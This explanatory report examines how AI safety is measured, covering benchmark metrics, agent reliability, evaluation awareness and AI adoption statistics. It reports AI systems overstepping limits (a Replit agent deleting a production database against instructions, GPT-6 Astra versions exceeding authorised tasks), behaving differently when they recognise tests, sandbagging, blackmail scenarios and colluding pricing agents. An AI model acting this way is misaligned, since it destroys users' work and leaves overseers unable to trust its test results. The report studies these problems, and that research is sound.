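For answers given at a single confidence level, the Brier score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), where c is the stated confidence, p is the share of answers that are right, and lower scores are better. Only the first term measures calibration. Suppose one model always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always gives 80% and is right 90% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The second is underconfident but scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, which looks better because the model is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based only on the first term.

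### What a high or low correlation means

A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with capability. The study compared very small models with much larger ones, and most skills improve together over such a wide range. Similarly, height correlates strongly with vocabulary among schoolchildren aged 5 to 16, but hardly at all within a single class. Leading models are similar in capability, like children in the same class, so a difference between two of them in ETHICS scores may have little to do with capability.

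A test can also measure a real safety property that improves with capability. A model that understands prescriptions better will make fewer dangerous mistakes with them. Ren and colleagues accept this but argue that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that making models larger won't solve. A test that correlates with capability is still useful for comparing two training methods on the same model, since the model's capability stays roughly the same.

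Nor does a low correlation make a test good. A benchmark that awarded marks by tossing a coin would have a correlation near zero. A real example comes from Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, who examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads 571 records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. They compared several ways of scoring the labels:

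| Score on R-Judge | Correlation with MMLU | What a constant answer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity (share of safe records labelled safe) | 0.16 | 1.0 for always answering "safe" |
| F1 (the benchmark's official score) | 0.76 | 0.69 for always answering "unsafe" |
| Balanced accuracy (average over safe and unsafe records) | 0.71 | 0.5 for either |

F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so that program would score 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly leaves unflagged, is nearly independent of capability, but a program that never gives a warning gets a perfect score. Balanced accuracy is the only one of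 the three on which a program that always gives the same answer scores no better than guessing. It correlates strongly with capability, so a developer who chose the score least correlated with capability would choose the wrong one here.

### Whether the pattern holds for newer models

Wang and colleagues also tested whether capability, measured as the average of MMLU and GPQA scores, predicts behaviour in newer models. Among 20 models from 2024 and 2025, capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer service tasks. Among 21 models, its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44, so the more capable models tended to behave worse, but this correlation weakened to −0.16 when the team expanded the group to 40 models. The correlation between capability and resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.08 with 21 models to 0.34 with 41, whereas Ren and colleagues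 had found negative values.

The team could not establish that either correlation had changed, because the uncertainty ranges for both comparisons include no change. Small groups of models can easily produce strong correlations by chance. At one point, results from seven models suggested a trade-off between recognising safe records and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. They ran each model only once per benchmark and describe all their results as exploratory. A correlation between safety and capability is best read as describing only the models tested, and it may not hold for others.

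Models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on which company had made them, which suggests that behaviour depends on more than ability. The companies' training methods may explain the difference, though the study cannot show this. Another possible explanation is that MMLU and GPQA miss some of the abilities an agent needs.

Even a good set of safety tests may not produce a single meaningful safety score. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the statistical ability curve described earlier to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. A single underlying ability explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. The researchers named these three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of 0.01, so knowing how readily a model refuses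 barely helps predict whether it tells the truth.

Averaging can also hide whether a model refuses too much or too little. Two of the eight benchmarks score a model on refusing harmful requests, and another scores it on answering harmless requests that sound harmful. A model that refused everything would be useless, but it would score 100, 100 and 0, for an average of 67. A model that handled 70% of each set correctly would average only slightly more, at 70.

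### What safety benchmarks leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey of safety benchmarks. It reviewed 210 of them and compared them with the methods of safety engineering. The researchers classified the benchmarks by hand, so they advise treating the exact counts as approximate.

A study of 210 safety benchmarks found that most test only for problems people already know about. Of the 210, 170 test for known risks with fixed questions or scenarios, such as a list of old jailbreaks. Another 33 are designed to find new forms of a known problem. Five test for failures that are documented in other fields of machine learning but usually left out of safety tests, such as the drop in performance when real data differ from the training data. Only two test for entirely unexpected behaviour. A model could do well on all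 170 fixed tests and still fail in a way that nobody thought to test.

Most benchmarks also give little information about how likely a failure is or how bad it would be. About 79% rely mainly on pass rates. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those justify their scale with evidence such as earlier research or an industry standard. Finally, many scores are only distantly related to harm. Halving a model's toxicity score, for example, does not necessarily halve the harm people suffer. Researchers use a set of prompts to represent safety and reduce the model's answers to a number, often without comparing that number with anything outside the test. About 68% of benchmarks use isolated exchanges of one question and one answer.

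Safety engineers define risk by how likely an event is and how severe its consequences are. Yu and colleagues recommend doing the same for AI, starting with how often users make each kind of request:

harmful answers per request = (1 − refusal rate) × share of requests of that kind.

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using the mix of requests in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Their printed results for violence and sexual content do not follow from the inputs they give, so the last column below shows recalculated results for all four.

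| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Harmful answers per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The refusal rates are all above 80%, but the estimated number of harmful answers varies by a factor of more than 800. The calculation assumes that real users word their requests like those in the benchmark, which is doubtful. It also leaves out severity, even though one answer that encourages a suicide may matter more than thousands of sexually explicit ones.

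Yu and colleagues therefore want severity scales with a clear basis, similar to the Abbreviated Injury Scale that doctors use for trauma. They also suggest adding a safety margin, as engineers do. Developers would treat a benchmark's failure rate as a minimum and assume a higher rate in use, because the test does not cover everything. Their other recommendations include listing the risks that a benchmark does not test, searching for new failures with automated attacks, drawing test cases from real conversations and revising the tests with people whom the system could harm. Some of these steps take little work, such as listing the untested risks, though only about a third of the benchmarks include such a list. Estimating real exposure takes much more work and usually needs data that only the companies have.

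### When one error is worse than another

An ordinary accuracy score counts every wrong item equally, even though some errors are more dangerous than others. In air traffic control, for example, a controller might tell a pilot to descend to flight level 240, or about 24,000 feet. If a language model records the level as 250, another aircraft may already be there. If it gets the name of the next controller wrong, the pilot will probably discover the mistake over the radio.

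Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious it would be to miss each kind of information. From the answers, the team, based mainly at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, gave each item a weight. Callsigns, runways and altitudes have a weight of 1, headings 0.8, conditions such as "after passing RIVER" 0.5 and the name of a controller 0.2. The obvious next step is a weighted average:

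linear score = Σ w_i m_i / Σ w_i.

Here w_i is an item's weight, and m_i is 1 if the model got it right and 0 if it did not. In the team's example, the wrong altitude still scores 0.68, because the model gets credit for everything else in the instruction. The researchers therefore prefer a geometric average, in which correct details cannot make up for a serious mistake:

geometric score = exp(Σ w_i ln(m_i + 0.00001) / Σ w_i).

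If the wrong items make up a share f of the total weight, the linear score is 1 − f and the geometric score is about 10^(−5f). An answer with the wrong altitude (f = 0.32) gets a linear score of 0.68 but a geometric score of 0.02. An answer with the wrong controller (f = 0.08) gets 0.92 and 0.39.

*AI Safety Failures Standard Metrics Miss* (Voss, 2026) reports that the team presented the work in October 2026 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. On 500 real instructions, GPT-5.4 scored 0.737 on a standard accuracy measure and 0.541 on the geometric score. The geometric formula is harsher by design, so the size of that gap proves little. Controllers' ratings of 200 outputs are better evidence, since they correlated more closely with the geometric score (0.68) than with standard accuracy (0.44). The new score also changed some rankings. GPT-5.1 beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash on standard accuracy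 but trailed it on the geometric score.

However, the formula solves the problem only within one instruction. Suppose one model names the wrong controller in each of four instructions, while another gets one altitude wrong and everything else right. Both average 0.92 on the linear score. On the geometric score, the first averages 0.39 and the second 0.76. The model that sent an aircraft to the wrong altitude scores much higher because its three perfect instructions offset the dangerous one. Anyone using such a score should count critical errors separately.

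In a second test, models checked whether a pilot had repeated an instruction correctly and judged how dangerous any mistake was. GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus scored similarly on detecting whether there was a mistake, at 79.4% and 77.8%. But GPT-4o mini rated the danger too low in 45.9% of all cases, compared with 4.9% for Qwen-Plus. An operator who saw only the detection scores might choose GPT-4o mini, which underrated danger about nine times as often. The test used artificial mistakes in fixed proportions, so these rates don't predict how often the models would fail in real air traffic control.

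### Success that does not repeat

Two agents can have the same accuracy and behave very differently when someone gives them the same task again. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this by running every task several times:

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)².

For each task, p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest has an accuracy of 60% and a consistency of 1. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task has the same accuracy but a consistency of 0.04. A company can give the first agent only the tasks it handles well, but can't trust the second on any task. If the company needs five correct results in a row on one task, the first agent will produce them on 60% of tasks, while the second has about an 8% chance on any task. The 95% and 99% time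 horizons calculated earlier would not show this difference, because they average over many tasks of the same length.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University used 12 such metrics to test 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA (a set of research tasks) and τ-bench (a simulated airline help desk), and ran each task five times. Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models coped well when the researchers made the models' tools fail, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models.

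The most serious objection to measuring reliability separately is that it will improve anyway as accuracy rises, which is true near the top of the scale. An agent with average accuracy A must have a consistency of at least (2A − 1)², which is 0.81 at 95% accuracy but only 0.04 at 60%. Rabanser and colleagues reply that agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks and that developers keep moving to harder ones. Consistency has to be measured at 60% accuracy because it can be almost anything.

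Their metrics also have weaknesses. An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent, which may help explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. A third of the overall reliability score is a Brier score, and Ren and colleagues showed that Brier scores mostly follow accuracy across different models. Some of the measured gain in reliability may therefore be a gain in accuracy. The team also used only one harness for each benchmark, so results could differ with another.

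The researchers kept harmful actions out of the overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would have an excellent average. They report these actions separately:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation.

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, and a major violation has a severity of 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks and an agent that commits a major violation in 1% both score 0.99. If the minor violation is a small billing error and the major one exposes customers' private data, few companies would consider the two agents equal.

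How consistent a system must be depends on whether a person checks its work. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion from an assistant that is right 90% of the time, but the same assistant may be unacceptable if it acts alone. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI agent from the coding company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

### Behaviour during a test and outside it

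An agent that deletes a database by mistake may be unreliable. Another agent may be able to follow its instructions but tend not to, and this tendency is called a propensity. Tests of propensity assume that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. That assumption may not hold if the model can recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model takes an unauthorised action in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see the action in only 1% of their runs (0.2 × 5%). As the model gets better at recognising tests, the measured rate falls further, even if its behaviour in real tasks stays the same. More capable models may well recognise tests more often, so safety scores could improve without the models behaving more safely. Scenarios with obviously fictional plots, such as the blackmail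 tests that Wang and colleagues used, seem particularly easy to recognise as tests.

Some kinds of pretence leave traces in a model's answers. Rivera and colleagues looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. They estimated how hard each question was and looked for unlikely patterns, such as failing easy questions and passing hard ones. This method caught 90% of runs in which models were told to underperform only on certain topics, and 97% of runs in which a trigger in the question set off the behaviour. It also wrongly flagged 10% of honest runs, so if sandbagging is rare, most flagged models would be honest. For example, if 10 models in 1,000 were sandbagging on certain topics, the method would flag about nine of them and 99 honest ones.

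The method worked poorly when a model underperformed equally on everything, because it looked like an honest but weaker model. Comparing its answers with its earlier results caught most of these cases, but this requires an earlier result that testers can trust. The researchers had instructed the models to sandbag, and a model that had learned during training to hide its sandbagging would probably be harder to catch. None of these checks would expose a model that behaves well in every test and badly only in use, since they compare one set of test answers with another.

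Tests can still catch bad behaviour, as several cases in 2026 showed. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. A higher score in mathematics or programming would not have revealed this problem, and might have been a reason to release the model sooner.

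The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described similar behaviour in an early version of GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web, the model attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task more than four times as often as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The result shows that a model with higher capability scores can be more likely to exceed its instructions, but not how often customers would see such behaviour, because the institute had switched off OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards. Bad behaviour in a test shows that a model can and sometimes will exceed its limits. Good behaviour is weaker evidence because of evaluation awareness, since the model may have kept to its limits only because it recognised the test.

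### Capability as an early warning

Many people who accept all of these criticisms still consider capability the best early warning, because a system cannot do deliberate harm that it is unable to do. The chance that a model carries out a particular attack is

P(attack) = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(nobody stops it, if it tries).

Each of the last two terms is at most 1, so the risk cannot exceed the first term. If a model has a 1% chance of being able to carry out an attack, the risk is at most 1%, however badly the model behaves. The other two terms are harder to rely on, because a new prompt or further training can change what a model tends to do, and in cases of misuse the person supplies the intent. A terrorist with an openly available model can try to train away its refusals but cannot easily give it knowledge it lacks.

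The correlations support part of this argument. On WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, capability correlated with safety at −81% to −88% across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so more capable models strongly tended to know more dangerous facts. Li and colleagues also report early signs from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to manipulate or misbehave more on their own. Some models also appear safe only because they lack capability. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, gives a safe score to an agent that attempts the task and fails. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 that Wang and colleagues compared. Its safety score could fall if it became more competent, even if it attempted no more harmful tasks.

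The argument works less well for accidents, which often happen because a system lacks ability, as when a model misreads an altitude or refunds the wrong amount. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the most capable models broke the fewest rules at the simulated help desk, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong sum. Higher capability can therefore indicate a greater risk of cyberattacks and a lower risk of billing errors from the same model.

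A low capability score can also mislead, because sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or a poor harness can hide a model's ability. A high score is a good reason to test a model's behaviour, but not a substitute for doing so. Once several companies have models that can carry out the same attack, the potential harm is high for all of them, and the differences in risk come from what the models tend to do and how well people can stop them.

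## Effects that appear only at the scale of society

Suppose an AI system fails on 1 task in 10,000 and people give it a million tasks a day, so it fails 100 times a day. The developer then releases a version that fails on only 1 task in 100,000, and people like it so much that they give it 30 million tasks a day. Although the new version is ten times as reliable, the number of failures triples to 300 a day because people use it so much more.

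The calculation is

failures per day = failure rate × tasks per day,

so failures fall only if the rate drops faster than use grows. Whether society is worse off also depends on what people would have done without the system. If they had done all 30 million tasks themselves and got 1 in 10,000 wrong, there would have been 3,000 failures a day instead of 300. If nobody would have attempted the tasks at all, the 300 failures are all new.

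An average failure rate also doesn't show who is affected by the failures. Suppose 1% of the 30 million tasks are in a language that the system handles badly, and it fails on 1 in 5,000 of them. Speakers of that language then have 60 failures a day, and everyone else has 240. The overall rate is still 1 in 100,000, but a fifth of the failures are in that language, and its tasks fail twice as often as the average task did before the upgrade. Sometimes one group benefits and another is left worse off, as with the automated call centres that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe.

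### Shared flaws and chain reactions

Some effects come from many AI systems acting together. Goemans and colleagues call these diffusion effects and argue that nobody can predict them by studying one model. In a monoculture, one or a few models become dominant, so a subtle flaw in one of them turns up almost everywhere. In a cascading failure, mistakes by some AI agents trigger mistakes by others in connected systems such as financial markets.

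When many employers use the same model, the resulting monoculture can do harm even if the average error rate stays the same. Suppose a qualified woman applies for ten jobs, and each employer's screening software wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the ten programs make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same model and it treats her application the same way every time, the chance is 10%. Qualified applicants average one wrongful rejection each in both cases, but in the monoculture a tenth of them are rejected by all ten employers and the rest by none. A benchmark that measures accuracy on qualified applicants would score the software at 90% in both cases.

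Real cases would fall between these extremes, because employers give a model different instructions. A monoculture also has the advantage that one repair can fix the flaw for everyone. The market is not yet close to having a single supplier. According to Inc. Russia, 44.8% of US customers of the financial platform Ramp paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6% paid OpenAI, and a company can pay both. Models from different companies may still share flaws if their developers trained them on similar data.

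For cascades, the important number is how many further failures each failure causes on average. Call it R. If R is below 1, the expected total from one initial failure is

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R).

The total is 2 failures when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. When R is 1 or above, the chain can continue until it runs out of systems or somebody stops it. If each agent starts passing its results to twice as many others, R might rise from 0.45 to 0.9. The total would then rise from 1.8 failures to 10, even though no model had changed.

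Agents can also cause harm together without any of them malfunctioning. Goemans and colleagues mention miscoordination, conflict and collusion. For example, two shops' pricing agents might keep raising prices in response to each other until customers of both shops pay too much, though neither agent would behave unusually if tested alone. The researchers recommend testing agents in groups and giving each agent an ID so that people can trace its actions. They argue convincingly that such failures are possible, but they don't estimate how common they are, and they concede that it is difficult even to establish a baseline for diffusion effects today, let alone forecast them.

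### What incident databases count

Incident databases are the most direct attempt to count failures of AI systems in use. The AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports, which its editors group by event. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. The imaginary system at the start of this section would alone produce about 110,000 failures a year, so such a database can hold only a tiny and unusual sample of them.

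The size of that sample depends on how many failures journalists report. Suppose newspapers cover 2% of 1,000 serious failures one year and 5% of 800 the next. The database would gain 20 entries the first year and 40 the second, even though the real number of failures fell by a fifth. Grouping reports into incidents can also distort the count. If two newspapers describe the same event differently, an editor or a program may record it twice. A faulty benefits system that harms thousands of people may count as one incident.

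These databases are still useful for learning that a kind of failure exists and how it happened. They are a poor guide to whether AI is becoming safer because they omit unreported failures and the number of tasks that went well. Laws that require companies to report incidents, such as California's SB 53, can reduce the dependence on the press, but only for the serious incidents the laws define.

### How many businesses use AI

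Far more data exist on adoption, but the figures range from a quarter of businesses to nearly nine in ten. The most closely watched series comes from the US Census Bureau. Every two weeks, the bureau sends a survey to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, so each is due to answer every 12 weeks, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

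Until autumn 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services", and by then about 10% said yes. In November it changed those words to "in any of its business functions", and the share jumped to 17%. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, explains that many businesses were already using AI for things like marketing and administration, which the old question missed. In the European Union, 35% of firms with AI use it for marketing and sales, and only about 21% for production.

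The old question had misled researchers. Surveys of workers found that 35% to 40% used AI on the job when only 5% to 7% of firms said they did, and several early papers took this as a sign that AI was spreading slowly through businesses. The St. Louis Fed's economists call that gap "mostly illusory", but their explanation does not account for all of it. They projected from the European pattern that 34% of US firms used AI for some purpose in early 2025. Later in the year, half that share reported using AI in response to the new question. The economists suspect that the European survey records more AI use because it lists eight specific kinds of AI.

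Short-term movements misled people as well. In late 2025, the Census figures seemed to show that large companies were using AI less, and a separate survey found that workers' use had fallen from 46% in June to 37% in September. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* called demand "surprisingly flimsy". But the share of businesses using AI then rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among companies with at least 250 employees, the share was 37% in the spring, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and 40.7% by October. Figures for a single industry can be especially erratic. In health care, the share fell from 21.6% to 18.6% in one survey in early 2026 and rose to 21.8% in the next.

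In October 2026, the Bureau changed the question again because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The form now uses the term "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this was formerly AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that in the first results, the share of businesses answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while "yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. Among businesses that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. In the following survey, 25.0% of all businesses said yes. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether adoption really paused.

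The measured rate of AI adoption also depends on whether one counts firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of US firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms employed 32% of workers. Suppose nine firms with ten employees each do not use AI and one firm with 110 employees does. Only 10% of the firms use AI, but 55% of the workers are at a firm that does, even if only one person there has ever used it.

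Other organisations study different groups. Ramp tracks which of its customers pay for AI, but the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that this misses free tools and AI features inside other software. Ramp's customers are also more digital than most businesses. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 people who had completed its programme for small businesses (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026), and they may well be keener on new technology than other owners. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) includes a survey of workers, and Deutschlandfunk's *Jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) gives official figures for Germany.

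| Group | Measure | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses with employees | Used AI in any function in the past two weeks | 25.0% | Early November 2026 |
| German firms with ten or more staff | Use AI | 37% | 2026 |
| US workers | Use generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 |
| US customers of Ramp | Pay for AI | 56.8% | October 2026 |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Executives report active use | 69% | Published early 2026 |
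| Graduates of the Goldman Sachs programme | Business has adopted AI | 86% | August 2026 |

These figures measure different things, so they do not contradict one another. TechInformed reports that, according to the Federal Reserve, the figures also vary partly because a manager may not know what staff are using and people may give the answer they think sounds good.

Surveys of firms' expectations have recently been a good early signal of adoption. Bonney and colleagues found that firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, and by late June 2026 it was 21.7%. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that firms' plans for the first half of 2025 had also been accurate. But two correct forecasts during steady growth do not show that firms would anticipate a sudden change.

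### Depth of use

A business counts as an adopter whether one employee drafts an occasional email with AI or a team of agents writes all its software. Yet in October 2026, the median Ramp customer spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the median among the top 1% spent about $10,200, 625 times as much. According to Inc. Russia, Ramp's chief economist estimates that about 1% of the companies supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers.

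Spending is also an imperfect measure of use, because use can grow much faster than spending when prices fall. In Ramp's data, companies' AI spending rose 1.65% in October, while the average price of a million tokens fell 21%. If companies had spent all that money on tokens, they would have bought about 29% more of them (1.0165 / 0.79 = 1.29).

Time spent using AI is another measure of depth. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two thirds of executives used AI regularly, but executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week. In the Goldman Sachs sample, 86% of the businesses had adopted AI but 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, so the adoption rate is weak evidence of how much work AI does.

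### Jobs for young workers

So far, few firms report that AI has changed how many people they employ. About nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey saw no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected employment to rise by 0.5%. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners who used AI had not changed their workforce because of it, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added some. In a research note, Jessica Liu and Douglas Webber found no sign that industries or firms with more AI advertised fewer jobs.

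These results could hide a large effect on a small group. If young people in highly exposed jobs made up 2% of the workforce and their employment fell by 15%, total employment would fall by 0.3%. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to look for such an effect, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. The relative decline would be 13% if employment in exposed jobs fell by 4.3% while other employment grew by 10%, so the figure does not mean that 13% of these workers lost their jobs.

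The cause is disputed. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when interest rates were rising and technology companies were ending a hiring boom. Programming is among the occupations most exposed to AI, so all three could have reduced jobs for young programmers at about the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm, which accounts for changes that affect the whole firm equally. But a firm could still have cut new software projects because borrowing had become expensive, while keeping its receptionists. The pattern is a good reason to watch this group closely, but it cannot show how many of the jobs would exist without AI because, unlike the randomised trials described earlier, there is no comparison group in an economy without AI.

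### Electricity and companies' own data

Electricity use is harder to misreport than survey answers because power companies meter it. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or around 1.5% of the world's electricity. AI accounts for only part of this use, because data centres also run services such as video streaming and cloud storage.

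Efficiency gains can mislead in the same way as reliability gains. If the energy per task falls to a tenth and people do 30 times as many tasks, total consumption triples. Total electricity use is therefore the right measure of strain on a power grid, though national averages can hide a serious local shortage. It provides almost no information about other effects, since an hour of useful medical research and an hour of fraud may use the same amount of power.

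AI companies have the best data on exposure because they can see what people ask. In 2025, OpenAI and academic economists published a study of ChatGPT that reported about 700 million weekly users and found that most messages were unrelated to work. The study covered consumer accounts, so it left out much business use. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the kind of job they resemble, and software work was the largest category in its first report.

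Both companies classify the conversations with AI, choose which results to publish, and see only their own customers' conversations. If someone hides a crime behind innocent questions, the conversation will probably be classified as innocent. The data also show what people asked for, but not whether the answer was right or what they did with it. Goemans and colleagues want companies to share usage statistics in ways that preserve privacy, which would at least let outsiders fill in the second term of the exposure formula.

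### Which indicator would detect what

The delays below are rough estimates that assume people collect and publish the data as they do now. Finding the cause of a change usually takes much longer than noticing it.

| Effect | Indicator most likely to detect it | Likely delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More businesses use AI | Census survey | About three weeks | Changes of wording, and no measure of depth |
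| Existing users rely on AI more | Spending data and companies' usage data | About a month for spending, irregular for usage | Falling prices and unrepresentative customers |
| Employers hire fewer young people | Payroll records | Months to notice, perhaps years to agree on the cause | Other economic changes at the same time |
| AI strains a power grid | Local electricity demand | Planned data centres give notice in advance | AI is mixed with other computing |
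| A conspicuous accident | Incident database | Days to weeks | Depends on press coverage |
| A small error affects many people | Company logs or complaints | Months, years or never | Each case looks trivial |
| A cascade | Monitoring of the affected system, such as a stock exchange | Minutes to days, once it has started | No early warning |

A small error that many organisations share is especially easy to overlook. In the hiring example, each of the ten employers would see an ordinary rejection rate. Someone would have to combine their records to discover that they kept rejecting the same people, and competing employers rarely share such data.

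### Whether impact has to wait for adoption

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the largest effects of AI will come slowly. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the creation of useful products and the adoption of those products across the economy. Adoption can move only as fast as people, organisations and laws change, and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Their main historical comparison is electricity. Factory productivity did not rise much until decades after owners could buy electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. On this view, a jump in benchmark scores greatly overstates how much the world is about to change.

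The evidence on depth supports them better than the old Census figures did. Three years after ChatGPT appeared, most executives reported no effect on productivity, and they forecast a gain of only 1.4% over three years, which is less than half a percentage point a year. But adoption rose by more than 40% in the 11 months to October 2026, and executives may not notice when individual workers produce more. Their forecasts could also be wrong if AI systems improve quickly.

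Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor object that some of the most important effects do not need wide adoption. One is the use of AI to speed up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic. If three laboratories doubled their pace of research this way, they would be at most three of the 1.2 million businesses on the Census panel, and the adoption rate would hardly change. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that faster invention does not make hospitals or courts change faster. That is a good reply about productivity, but a weaker one about damage that a more capable system could cause before anyone outside the laboratory adopts it. The hack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, for example, happened during a test.

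Harm from misuse does not depend on wide adoption either. If one person in 700 million uses a model to help start an epidemic, the usage statistics for that week will look normal. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society should put much of its defence outside the model, for example in email filters that stop phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Such defences can work well. Goemans and colleagues cite a US government plan requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers with strict screening, which protects even people who have never used AI.

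But defences have to spread too. If organisations change slowly, many will also be slow to install better filters or repair software flaws that AI has found, while an attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out. Slow diffusion is a reason to worry less about sudden mass unemployment, but it may make a single attack more dangerous.

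## Measures of risk that combine several kinds of evidence

Most AI companies' safety policies contain if-then rules, which require the company to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level on tests of a dangerous capability. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object that these rules never measure risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. Several proposals try to measure risk by combining test scores with other evidence, such as the number of attackers, the speed of progress or the way a company uses its chips.

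### Multiplying the parts of a risk

Quantitative risk models start from a simple product:

expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × damage per success.

AI can change every factor. It may bring in new attackers, let each of them attack more often, help more attacks succeed or make each success more costly. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
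|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal gangs | 50 | 60 | 1.2× |
| Attacks per gang per year | 40 | 60 | 1.5× |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7.5% | 1.5× |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1× |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $59.4 million | 2.97× |

No factor rises by more than half, but the harm almost triples. Errors multiply in the same way. If all four estimates with AI were half the true values, the true harm would be 16 times the estimate, about $950 million. Independent errors partly cancel out, but if each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two, the product is still typically wrong by a factor of about four.

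Murray and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation SaferAI, built models of this kind for nine cyber threats, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by highly capable groups. One model covers gangs that break into small and medium-sized companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. In the version without AI, 10 gangs each make 200 attacks a year. Each attack has a 6.4% chance of success, and each success causes about $0.8 million in damage. Multiplying these figures gives about $102 million in damage a year.

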